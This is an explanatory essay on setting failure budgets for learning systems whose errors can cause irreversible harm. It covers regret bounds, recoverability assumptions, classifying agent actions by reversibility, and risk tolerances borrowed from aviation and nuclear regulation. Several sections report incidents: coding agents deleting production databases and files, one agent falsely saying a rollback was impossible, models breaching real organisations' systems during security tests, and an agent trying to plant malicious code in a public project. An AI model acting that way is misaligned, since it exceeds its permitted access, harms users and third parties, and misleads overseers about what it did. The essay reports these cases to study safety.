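# Tolerable failure budgets when AI learning involves irreversible harms

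## What a failure budget is, and why regret bounds leave it open

A failure budget is a limit on how many failures a learning system may make, or on their total size, before it must stop. A failure, or constraint violation, is an action or episode that breaks a stated safety limit, such as when a delivery robot passes too close to a pedestrian or a dosing program exceeds the permitted maximum. Most failures do no lasting damage, but a few cause irreversible harm, also called terminal harm, which no later good performance, repair or payment can undo. The people who set the budget want to keep terminal harm improbable, but they can usually count only ordinary failures.

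Machine learning already has a theory of how many mistakes a learner makes while becoming competent. Its central quantity is regret, the total amount by which a learner does worse than some comparison policy over the same period, and many of its main results are upper bounds on regret. These bounds generally do not work as failure budgets, partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because of the theory's assumptions about the world.

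### A thousand failures in a million steps

Suppose a learner is judged over T = 1,000,000 steps, called the horizon, and its failures grow as the square root of the number of steps. It fails about 1,000 times, or on 0.1% of its steps. This percentage shrinks towards zero as T grows, which learning theory counts as success.

Now let one failure in 1,000 turn out to be terminal. This fraction is the terminal share, q, and for the moment each failure turns terminal independently of the others. The learner gets through one failure with probability 0.999 and through a thousand with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%. The chance of at least one terminal harm is therefore about 63%. A longer horizon improves the failure rate and worsens the outcome:

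| Horizon T | Failures | Failure rate | Chance of at least one terminal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

The risk of ruin depends on the total number of failures, which grows without limit even as the average per step goes to zero. The hazard, h_t, is the probability of terminal harm at step t, given the history and no terminal harm so far. Near the end of the run, the learner fails about once in 2,000 steps, so the hazard is about one in two million, and an inspector who looked only at the final version would find little to object to. But the probability of surviving the whole run is the product of (1 − h_t) over all million steps, and half of the failures occur in the first quarter of them.

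Running the same arithmetic backwards gives a rough estimate of how large a budget can be. If someone accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin (the tolerance, ε), then with q = 1/1,000 the learner may fail ten times, since 1 − 0.999^10 is just under 1%. The learner in the example reaches its tenth failure around step 100. A fuller calculation has to allow for losses of different sizes and for income that replenishes the budget. Actuaries have a model of ruin that does both.

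Averages can also mislead about which action is better. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Its expected lifetime earnings are 90 × 0.99/0.01 = 8,910 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

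### How learning theory counts mistakes

In online learning, the learner has to act at every step while it is still finding out what works, and its early mistakes count against it. The usual model of its environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A constraint is a safety limit the learner has to stay within while it pursues reward. A reset returns the learner to a starting state.

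The learner does not know the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to explore. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, describes exploration as playing sub-optimally to gain information, and exploitation as playing for the highest score when no information seems to be lacking. Regret is the price of the first. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, write it in a common form:

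Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here ρ* is the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve, and r_t is the reward the learner received at step t. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T. An algorithm with sublinear regret is called "no-regret". *Online Learning* (2019), an introduction to the field, defines the term as regret divided by T tending to zero or below. If each failure reduces the reward by one unit and the learner otherwise plays perfectly, the learner in the example has a regret of 1,000 and still counts as no-regret.

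The regret bound for UCRL2, a standard algorithm, grows roughly as the square root of T. Boone's algorithm does much better in the long run, with regret that grows as the logarithm of T times a constant that reflects the environment's difficulty. An earlier lower bound by Boone and Maillard shows that no learner that performs consistently well across such environments can improve on this. The logarithm grows slowly, reaching only about 14 when T is a million, but it grows without limit, and Boone attributes the dominant part of the regret to exploration alone. So a good learner generally never stops making inferior choices, though it makes them less and less often. An inferior choice need not be a failure in the safety sense, but the definition of regret doesn't distinguish between the two.

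### The Heaven or Hell problem

The learner in the example survives most of its errors and can learn from them. In the simplest environment where a learner cannot recover from an error, only one decision matters, the choice between two untried actions. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early statement of the problem using two possible worlds. In both, the first output decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the worlds differ only in which output is the good one. Over T steps, a system that knows its world collects a total reward of T. A system that doesn't know its world will collect nothing in one of the two, whichever output it chooses. Choosing by coin toss yields T/2 on average in either world,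 so the regret is still proportional to T. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and uses it to show that online learning in MDPs can have no general guarantee without further assumptions.

A cautious learner cannot avoid high regret by sticking to a familiar action. Suppose that action pays 1/2 at every step, while one untried action leads permanently either to Heaven (1 per step) or to Hell (0 per step). Over T steps, a learner that never tries the new action forgoes T/2 if it leads to Heaven, and one that tries it at once loses T/2 if it leads to Hell. Waiting does not help, because the familiar action yields no information about the other one. Trying the new action after t steps gives a regret of t/2 if it leads to Heaven and (T − t)/2 if it leads to Hell. The larger of the two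 is always at least T/4, which is 250,000 over a million steps. A better exploration schedule cannot fix this, but outside information might, such as prior knowledge of which actions are safe or a mentor whom the learner can ask.

Regret can be defined so that it reflects terminal harm. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1, which is about as bad as it could be. A sublinear bound on this regret would therefore be informative about ruin, but it is hard to prove one for an environment with traps, and most of the literature has avoided the problem.

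### The recoverability assumption

Tuynman and Ortner avoid the problem of irreversible harm in the usual way, by explicitly assuming that the learner can always recover after taking a wrong action once. Formally, they assume the MDP is "communicating", meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other state with positive probability. The diameter, D, measures how hard recovery can be. It is the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart, under the best policy for getting from one to the other. The regret bound for UCRL2 is proportional to D. A single inescapable trap makes D infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

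Boone's logarithmic result rests on the same assumption, which Boone calls "fairly standard", citing nine earlier papers as examples. The assumption matters a great deal even where nothing dangerous can happen. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers a family of environments in which a learner moves from one state to another with some fixed probability. If that probability is positive, however small, the best policy earns 1 per step in the long run. If it is zero, a different policy is best and earns only 1/2. A finite run of failed attempts is compatible with both cases, and the paper proves an impossibility result for learners without prior knowledge in such settings.

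Resets are another common device. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the standard online model gives the learner's actions no permanent effect, while online reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the learner starts afresh in each episode. The reset assumption holds for a board game or a simulator. A robot that has fallen over may only need someone to stand it up again, but nobody can undo the harm to a pedestrian it has hit. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already argued that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

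Another option is to keep the traps but score the learner only on how well it acts from its current state. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers such a criterion, which counts the fatal first choice as one wrong decision instead of the loss of T rewards. The argument for it is fairness, since a system that lacked the information to choose correctly does not deserve much blame. The criterion is a reasonable way to judge the learner but useless as the basis of a failure budget, because a learner that ruins everything at step 1 then shows one error in a million steps.

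Even this lenient standard is dangerous to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, in every computable environment, eventually act optimally from whatever situation they are in. Such an agent has to keep retrying every behaviour, because in some environment consistent with all it has seen, one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. If a behaviour stays available and each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least p, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it loses even the ability to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no path to near-maximal reward forever.

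The result applies to agents that have unlimited time and rule out no computable environment, so it does not imply that a learner with a finite horizon and good prior knowledge will fail. Cohen and colleagues also concede that the result justifies the recoverability assumption in one sense, since it shows how poor a learner's prospects are without it. They object that an algorithm built on the assumption may fail catastrophically when the assumption is false, whereas many other convenient idealisations lead to only marginal failures.

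For terminal harm, the appropriate target is stricter than sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step and multiply the payoffs, which gives the same product of (1 − h_t) as before. They then require the learner's total shortfall against a mentor to go to zero as the horizon grows, which they call subconstant regret. If the mentor is safe, the learner with 1,000 failures falls far short of this target because its risk rises with T.

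### Training, deployment and two kinds of budget

The learner could make its thousand failures in a simulator before deployment. The terminal share there is zero, so only the cost of computing limits the budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, a method that explores potentially unsafe behaviour in simulated runs of a learned model. In the real environment, it tracks costs and falls back on a known safe policy when the safety budget is at risk. Under the paper's assumptions, every real episode satisfies the safety constraint with a chosen high probability.

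In the running example, if the first 250,000 steps take place in a simulator, about 500 failures remain for the real world, and the chance of terminal harm is still 39%. To bring it below 1%, roughly the first 980,000 steps have to take place in the simulator, and the simulator has to resemble the world closely enough for what the agent learns to carry over. Plaut and colleagues doubt that a simulator can do this for sufficiently general agents, which will inevitably meet novel situations after deployment. A failure budget for training therefore cannot replace one for deployment.

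Recoverable losses and terminal harms also need separate budgets. Recoverable losses, such as money or broken parts, add up, and later gains can offset them, so a limit on their total size makes sense. Nothing offsets a terminal harm, so the budget has to limit its probability.

The difference can change which of two learners looks safer. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on simulated control tasks. On one of them, Ant, a method called A-Lag exceeded its cost budget in 18.4% of episodes and another, Safe AD, in 35.6%. Both had an excess cost of about 2.2, because A-Lag's overruns averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6. If the costs are recoverable, the two are equally expensive. If every overrun carries the same small chance of terminal harm, Safe AD is nearly twice as dangerous. And if only large overruns are ever fatal,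 A-Lag may well be the worse of the two. The costs alone cannot settle which case applies, which is why the work of setting a budget, or of judging someone else's, starts with the failures themselves:

1. Sort the failures into recoverable and irreversible.
2. Choose the tolerance ε and the horizon it covers.
3. Calculate the budget.
4. Correct it for large losses, shared causes and unknown rates.
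5. Test the learner's guarantee against it.
6. If the guarantee falls short, choose another way of learning.
7. Hold capital against the harm a deployed system may do.
8. Monitor the failures, and stop when the budget runs out.

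## Deciding which failures count as irreversible

Suppose the delivery robot scrapes a wall, crushes a parcel and knocks down a pedestrian. These failures differ in what anyone can do afterwards, which a count of failures doesn't measure. A painter can restore the wall. If the parcel held an ordinary kettle, the company can pay for a new one. If the pedestrian is permanently injured, neither kind of remedy is available. A failure is recoverable if someone can restore the earlier state, costly but repairable if the injured party will accept a substitute, and terminal if neither is possible.

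The same distinctions apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through tools such as databases and email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agents' actions as R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) or R4 (irreversible). R3 includes both repairable and terminal failures, because it covers recovery that needs a human's help and recovery that needs unbounded effort.

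In their scheme, exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the party responsible for the action already has the authority to write it back, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition. If a document leaks, a backup can restore it to its folder, but people will still have read it.

### A sorting procedure

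These conditions lead to a procedure that works for robots as well as for software:

1. List everything the failure changed, including money, promises, copies of data and people outside the system.
2. For each change, check whether a full record of the earlier state exists, whether someone with the authority to restore it can act in time, and whether outsiders have already seen or acted on the change. If restoration is possible, the change is recoverable.
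3. If it is not, name a substitute, its maximum cost and the person who has to accept it. If that person would accept, the change is costly but repairable.
4. Otherwise, class the change as terminal. Do the same with any change that nobody can classify.
5. Give the failure the worst class among its changes, and write down the evidence and the deadline for recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi follow the same cautious rules in steps 4 and 5. Their classifier assigns R4 to any action it does not recognise and classifies actions by their worst effect.

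A failure can be permanent without being severe. Nobody can recall an email that gives the wrong room for a meeting, but a second email repairs the harm. The person who sets the budget should therefore state in advance how serious a permanent harm must be to count as terminal. Without that threshold, trivial permanent effects would use up a budget meant for ruinous ones.

### Whose loss decides

Waghmare and Sufi judge restoration from the standpoint of the "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are being considered. This suits a decision about whether an agent may act without asking, but it can mislead someone setting a failure budget. An administrator may easily restore a file that the agent cannot, and a principal may accept compensation that the victim would have refused. A courier's insurance pays for a crushed parcel, but if the parcel held the only copy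 of a manuscript, the sender's loss is permanent.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, also counts an action as irreversible when compensation exists but its cost is prohibitive. Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on who pays it, since one that would bankrupt a small firm may be routine for its insurer.

Whoever controls the means of recovery could reasonably supply the evidence that restoration works, while whoever bears the loss decides whether a substitute is good enough. The operator can then judge damage to its own robots and files, but not damage to users or passers-by. When a harm falls on people who can't be consulted individually, such as everyone who relies on a public software library, the decision has to come from a regulator or a published standard on society's behalf. If the affected parties would classify a failure differently,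 the most severe classification should apply, because an operator's quick recovery doesn't help a third party who cannot recover.

### Chen's seven classes

An operator can also classify actions before they happen. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, does this with a few facts about each action: whether it binds a third party outside the system's control, whether it moves money and how much, whether it adds to stored data or overwrites and removes it, and whether the change is reversible within the same system. The classifier reads these facts from the tool's formal description and ignores the model's own account of what it is doing. It then applies the following tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

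| Test | Class | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Binds a third party | External commit | Pause and pass the request to a human |
| Moves money above a fixed cap | Monetary, high | Draft it for human approval |
| Moves money up to the cap | Monetary, low | Carry it out |
| Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Destructive | Log the proposed operation only |
| Overwrites or removes data reversibly | Modify write | Compute and record the change without applying it |
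| Only adds data | Additive write | Carry it out |
| Changes nothing | Read only | Carry it out |

If an action's price exceeds the remaining reserve of capital, the system takes the safe default. The order of the tests matters when an action meets several of them. A bank transfer that also notifies a vendor counts as an external commit, because Chen holds that a monetary loss can in principle have a price, but unilaterally reversing a third party's obligation cannot, under any budget. The cap on money does not change with the budget, so a system with a large budget cannot reclassify large refunds as small ones.

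Appending a line to a log is an additive write because it only adds data and doesn't bind anyone or move money, so it goes ahead. Overwriting a record that has a usable backup is a modify write, and the safe default is to record what would have changed without making the change. Dropping a database table is destructive, so the default is to add an entry to the audit log and leave the table in place. Sending an email to an outsider counts as an external commit under the first test, whatever the email contains, so it goes to a human, but saving the same email as a draft is only an additive write.

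The scheme depends on accurate tool descriptions. If outsiders can read the log, appending a customer's password to it discloses the password, but the classifier will catch this only if the tool's description mentions those readers. Someone also has to mark reversibility as yes or no beforehand, and the deletions of 2025 and 2026 show how hard that is to get right.

### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a user's live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The agent had called a recoverable harm irreversible, and a more trusting user might have given up on recovering the data.

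The data of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, seemed to move through all three classes. In April 2026 an agent deleted the firm's production database and the backups stored beside it. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting provider, Railway, first indicated that it could recover neither. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* described a restoration from a three-month-old backup. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the company then recovered everything. The backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

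The data loss was recoverable for PocketOS. Its customers also had a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). These rental firms cannot recover the lost hours, but money may compensate for them, so the failure was costly but repairable for the customers.

Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum about another deletion that April, an employee told a customer that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. Labeling "delete volume" as simply reversible or irreversible would therefore have been wrong for one of the two routes. Railway has since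 extended the 48-hour window to both.

A recovery copy is most useful where the agent cannot alter or delete it. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the professor got them back only because Dropbox kept a version history that Claude could not reach. Other victims may not have such a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. Editors can rebuild the season if the raw footage survives, but they cannot undo a missed release date.

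Chen's classifier would label most of these deletions destructive, and the safe default would have left the data in place. That works well for prevention, but the label is a poor record of the harm because most of the data was recovered.

### The cyber-test incidents and near misses

Anthropic's 2026 security tests did more lasting damage to confidentiality than to data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems before it was removed after about an hour. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident and reported that one model had also deleted a user account and downloaded user data.

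The affected organisations can replace credentials, clean their machines and perhaps recreate the account. They cannot undo the disclosure of copied data, so Waghmare and Sufi's rules put the disclosure in R4. Whether the disclosure counts as terminal in the budget depends on the severity threshold. A copy that stays in a developer's test records does less harm than a public leak.

Chen's first test suits these events because they all affected third parties, but the classifier might not have applied it. An agent in a security test typically works through a command line, which can do almost anything, so the tool's description gives little indication of whose machine a given command will reach. Chen explicitly leaves compromised credentials and full protection against data theft to other defences.

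A near miss is a failure that would have caused terminal harm if one more barrier had given way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, and AISI found no resulting harm. It also judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

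A failure budget should count each near miss as a full failure, because a failure is a broken safety limit whether or not harm follows. Waghmare and Sufi's convention of grading an action as if it had succeeded works well for assigning a near miss to a class. The record should also include what stopped the action, since a locked door will probably hold next time but an alert volunteer may be absent. A near miss counts as a nonterminal failure in the estimate of the terminal share q.

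### Harms that become permanent

Some harms are reversible only for a time. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so the class of a deletion depends on how quickly someone notices it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August, when even a monthly backup from before the incident would have expired. The deadline in step 5 is therefore useful only alongside a realistic estimate of how long detection takes. If detection usually takes longer than the deadline, the failure belongs in the terminal class from the start.

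Small harms can also add up to a permanent one. Suppose an agent corrupts ten records a day in a database that has only daily backups. Each error is recoverable on the day it happens, but after a week no clean copy remains. Chen treats a refund split into five smaller refunds, or a row-by-row deletion, as a single exposure under one budget. Such actions have to be grouped before they are tested against the cap, or five refunds just below it would all pass as low-value. Grouping also determines what counts as one failure. Cross mentions an agent that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, which could be counted as one failure or 48,000. Either unit can work if the operator chooses it in advance and estimates q in the same unit.

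Undoing a failure can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the original. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A more careful merge preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and made no change to the file when they overlapped. The longer an operator waits to undo a failure, the more legitimate work may complicate the recovery.

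Training raises a harder problem, because a failure can enter the data from which later models learn. *Revisable by Design* treats an agent's working context as always restorable, since an operator can cut the text back to an earlier point. A developer can also return to a saved copy of a model, but has to know when the failure began. After the security-test incidents, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of one fault, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but found no definitive root cause. Newer models showed the fault less often, and additional alignment training reduced it, so for now it looks damaging but repairable. However, once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

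### Learning reversibility from data

Researchers have also tried to train machines to recognize which actions are reversible. *POLAR* (2026) traces this work from Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) to Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021). Eysenbach and colleagues' agents learned how likely they were to get back to a starting state. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two observations from the same run came first. An intact vase always precedes its fragments, so the order is easy to predict and the change is probably irreversible. A robot that moves back and forth between two rooms produces both orders, so the network cannot tell which observation came first.

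The method needs no human labels, but it learns only from what happened, so it can mistake an action that was never undone for one that cannot be undone. For example, opening a door looks irreversible if nobody in the data ever closes one. The larger difficulty for terminal harm is that the data must contain examples of it, or events similar enough to generalise from, and a robot should not have to injure pedestrians to provide them.

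Later work on language-model agents relies more on explicit knowledge. *POLAR* uses a formal map of objects and their relations to find a sequence of steps that would undo an action, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low. An operator can inspect that sequence before approving the action. Waghmare and Sufi go further and have people declare a class for each tool, with AI assistance. These classes are easy to audit but subject to human error.

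### How misclassification shows

The most direct way to check whether a failure is reversible is to attempt the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled as restorable the act of saving a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. When they tested the documented undo command during an unfinished merge, it restored the files but lost the record of the merge. The opposite error occurred in the Replit and PocketOS cases, where recovery succeeded after someone had declared it impossible.

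Disagreement between reviewers is weaker evidence. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, agreed with 75, and rated 67 actions as harder to reverse and only 6 as easier. These figures don't measure accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. But nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction, and many concerned whether outsiders might see a change and who can reverse it. An operator could start by rechecking the labels that depend on those two assumptions.

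An agent's own opinion about whether a failure is reversible deserves little weight. Replit's agent was too pessimistic about undoing the damage, while one of Anthropic's research models described a step against a real system as harmless and reversible. Anthropic's analysis suggests that this description was a rationalisation. A lack of complaints from victims is also weak evidence that a failure did no lasting harm. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

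An operator who classifies a recoverable failure as terminal loses some useful autonomy and may abandon data that someone could have saved. The opposite error leads the operator to underestimate q and allow too many failures. In the running example, q = 1/1,000 allows ten failures at a 1% tolerance. If the operator has misclassified half of the terminal failures as recoverable, the true q is 1/500, so ten failures carry a risk of about 2% and the budget should have been five.

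## Choosing the tolerable probability of ruin

The budget of ten failures, or five if q is really 1/500, depends on a 1% tolerance that nobody has yet justified. The tolerance also needs to specify what counts as ruin, over what period, and across how many systems together. For the delivery robot, ruin might mean a permanent injury to a person, the period might be a million steps, and the systems might be either one robot or every robot the company operates. Changing any of these can change the risk that a 1% tolerance allows by orders of magnitude.

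### Horizons and fleets

Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of causing terminal harm in any year, which matches the 99.5% yearly solvency standard for EU insurers. Over a century, the chance of terminal harm is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 10,000.

Running many systems at once accumulates risk just as running one for many years does. If 1,000 independent deployments each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of terminal harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1000, or about 1%. Even if the deployments are not independent, this chance cannot exceed 1%, because the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the individual chances. But dependence can make the loss much larger, since one fault in a shared model may affect many deployments at once.

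A company with 1,000 delivery robots could give each robot its own budget of ten failures. Each robot would then meet the 1% tolerance, but if all of them used up their budgets, the chance of a terminal harm somewhere in the fleet would exceed 99.99%. If the tolerance covers the whole fleet, the 1,000 robots have to share a budget of ten failures.

### Why a constant hazard ends in ruin

Any constant yearly hazard above zero, however small, makes eventual ruin certain. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the yearly hazards, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_n). Each factor 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the product is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)). The chance of survival therefore goes to zero if the sum of the hazards grows without limit, as it does when the hazard is constant. At a constant hazard of one in a million a year, the chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 693,000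 years and keeps rising toward 100%.

The chance of ruin is also never more than the same sum, h₁ + h₂ + …, so hazards that add up to 1% over all future years keep the risk below 1% forever. A hazard that starts at 0.5% and halves every year meets this condition. A hazard of 0.5%/t in year t does not, because its sum grows without limit, but the sum grows so slowly that the risk after a century is only about 2.6%. An operator with a fixed end date could accept that schedule.

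A finite horizon is reasonable as long as any extension counts against the original total. An operator who instead allows a system a new 1% chance of ruin every year has in effect accepted a constant hazard, and the cumulative chance of ruin passes one half in the 69th year.

### Figures from other industries

Regulators and engineers in older industries have put numbers on rare disasters, but they count different events in different units:

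| Field | Event | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 | Reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 | Plant-year |
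| US highway bridges | Failure of a structural component | About 1 in 4,300 | 75-year design life |

The aviation figure of one per billion flight hours is the limit for each type of catastrophic system failure, though it is easy to misread as the accepted risk of a crash. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This allowed one per ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. The regulators assumed at most 100 types of such failure and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

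Dividing a total among its causes works for a learning system too, but the figure itself cannot be reused, because nobody can list everything a learner might do wrong. The FAA does not rely on probabilities for everything either. For some evacuation equipment, it accepts particular design features instead of a calculated probability. It also considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible, and a learner's mistakes resemble crew error more than they resemble the failure of a mechanical part.

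A more useful aviation rule here is another one, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. In AISI's security exercise, one alert maintainer kept an agent's malicious code out of a public software project. Relying on one maintainer would violate this rule even if that person were almost always alert.

Nuclear regulators distinguish the failure, a core melt, from the terminal harm, a large release of radioactive material. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, describes a 1983 trial policy under which a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commission dropped that number from its final policy in 1986 but proposed a guideline of 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release. In 1987, the commission's advisory committee proposed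 bringing back the core-damage figure as a subsidiary objective (NRC, 1997).

A reactor that only just met both figures would have a terminal share of 1/100, since one core melt in 100 would lead to a large release. A hundred such reactors running for 40 years would have a 33% chance of at least one core melt but only a 0.4% chance of a large release. The 1 in 10,000 limit on core melts assumes a containment building, so using it as a tolerance for terminal AI harm would carry over that assumption.

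The NRC's final policy also limits the risk to individuals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Comparing a new danger with familiar ones helps when nobody agrees on an absolute number. But this standard treats one accident that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate deaths. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal had raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that an accident with 1,000 deaths counted as much as nearly 4,000 separate deaths. A tolerance for harms that could affect a whole society needs a similar weighting or a separate limit.

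Bridge designers use a reliability index, the number of standard deviations between the expected safety margin and failure. The usual American target of 3.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over the design life, or 3 in a million per year. The calculation depends on long experience with traffic loads and the strength of steel and concrete. A learner has no comparable record, and its behaviour changes as it learns.

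These figures make the running example's 1% look lax. If the robot takes one step per second, a million steps last 278 hours, and a 1% risk over that time is about 360 times the hourly rate that the Concorde regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures. The robot need not meet the same rate, because an aircraft accident kills more people. If it had to, its tolerance would be about 1 in 36,000. With a terminal share q of 1/1,000, the failure budget of roughly ε/q would then be less than one failure. Whenever the tolerance is smaller than the terminal share, the operator has to make failures less dangerous, or prevent them altogether, before the robot can learn by trial and error.

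### Whether ruin may have a price

The strictest position is that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. Nassim Taleb and co-authors defended it in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) for harms that are both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits local losses, because the survivors can recover and later gains can compensate. Ruin rules out both, and even a small risk of it becomes a certainty if taken repeatedly. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk.

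The argument from repetition is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than zero tolerance. It requires only that the sum of all future hazards be finite and small, which is true of a small hazard that halves every year. Zero tolerance also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk. A hospital that rejects a dosing program that learns keeps its old procedure, which may kill patients too. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety, partly because a learning system may find ways to reduce risk that its designers did not foresee. Taleb's side still has a good argument about global harms, which is that estimates of tiny hazards are often wrong and nobody can correct them after ruin.

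Economists have tried to put a price on the risk. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of v at risk, so society should stop once v reaches 10. Jones starts with v = 6, and v rises as people get richer because they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

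- With logarithmic utility, v rises by 0.1 a year. Society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction.
- With a relative risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses its appeal faster. Society stops after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

The tolerance thus changes more than sevenfold depending on how much people are assumed to value additional wealth. Even in the more permissive case, the total is finite because society eventually stops.

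Delay can mean lost lives as well as lost wealth. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of everyone alive. If an AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 0.7% chance of extinction. Each year of waiting would then save more of these people than it lost only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

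This is a serious argument against treating delay as harmless, but the threshold depends on an extreme assumption about the benefit. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.07 points. The calculation also leaves out whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it, and it omits future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing but a delay would not. In a related objection, the NRC's advisory committee worried in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis would become the major factor in safety decisions instead of one consideration among several. The commission left its cost-benefit criterion out of the final policy.

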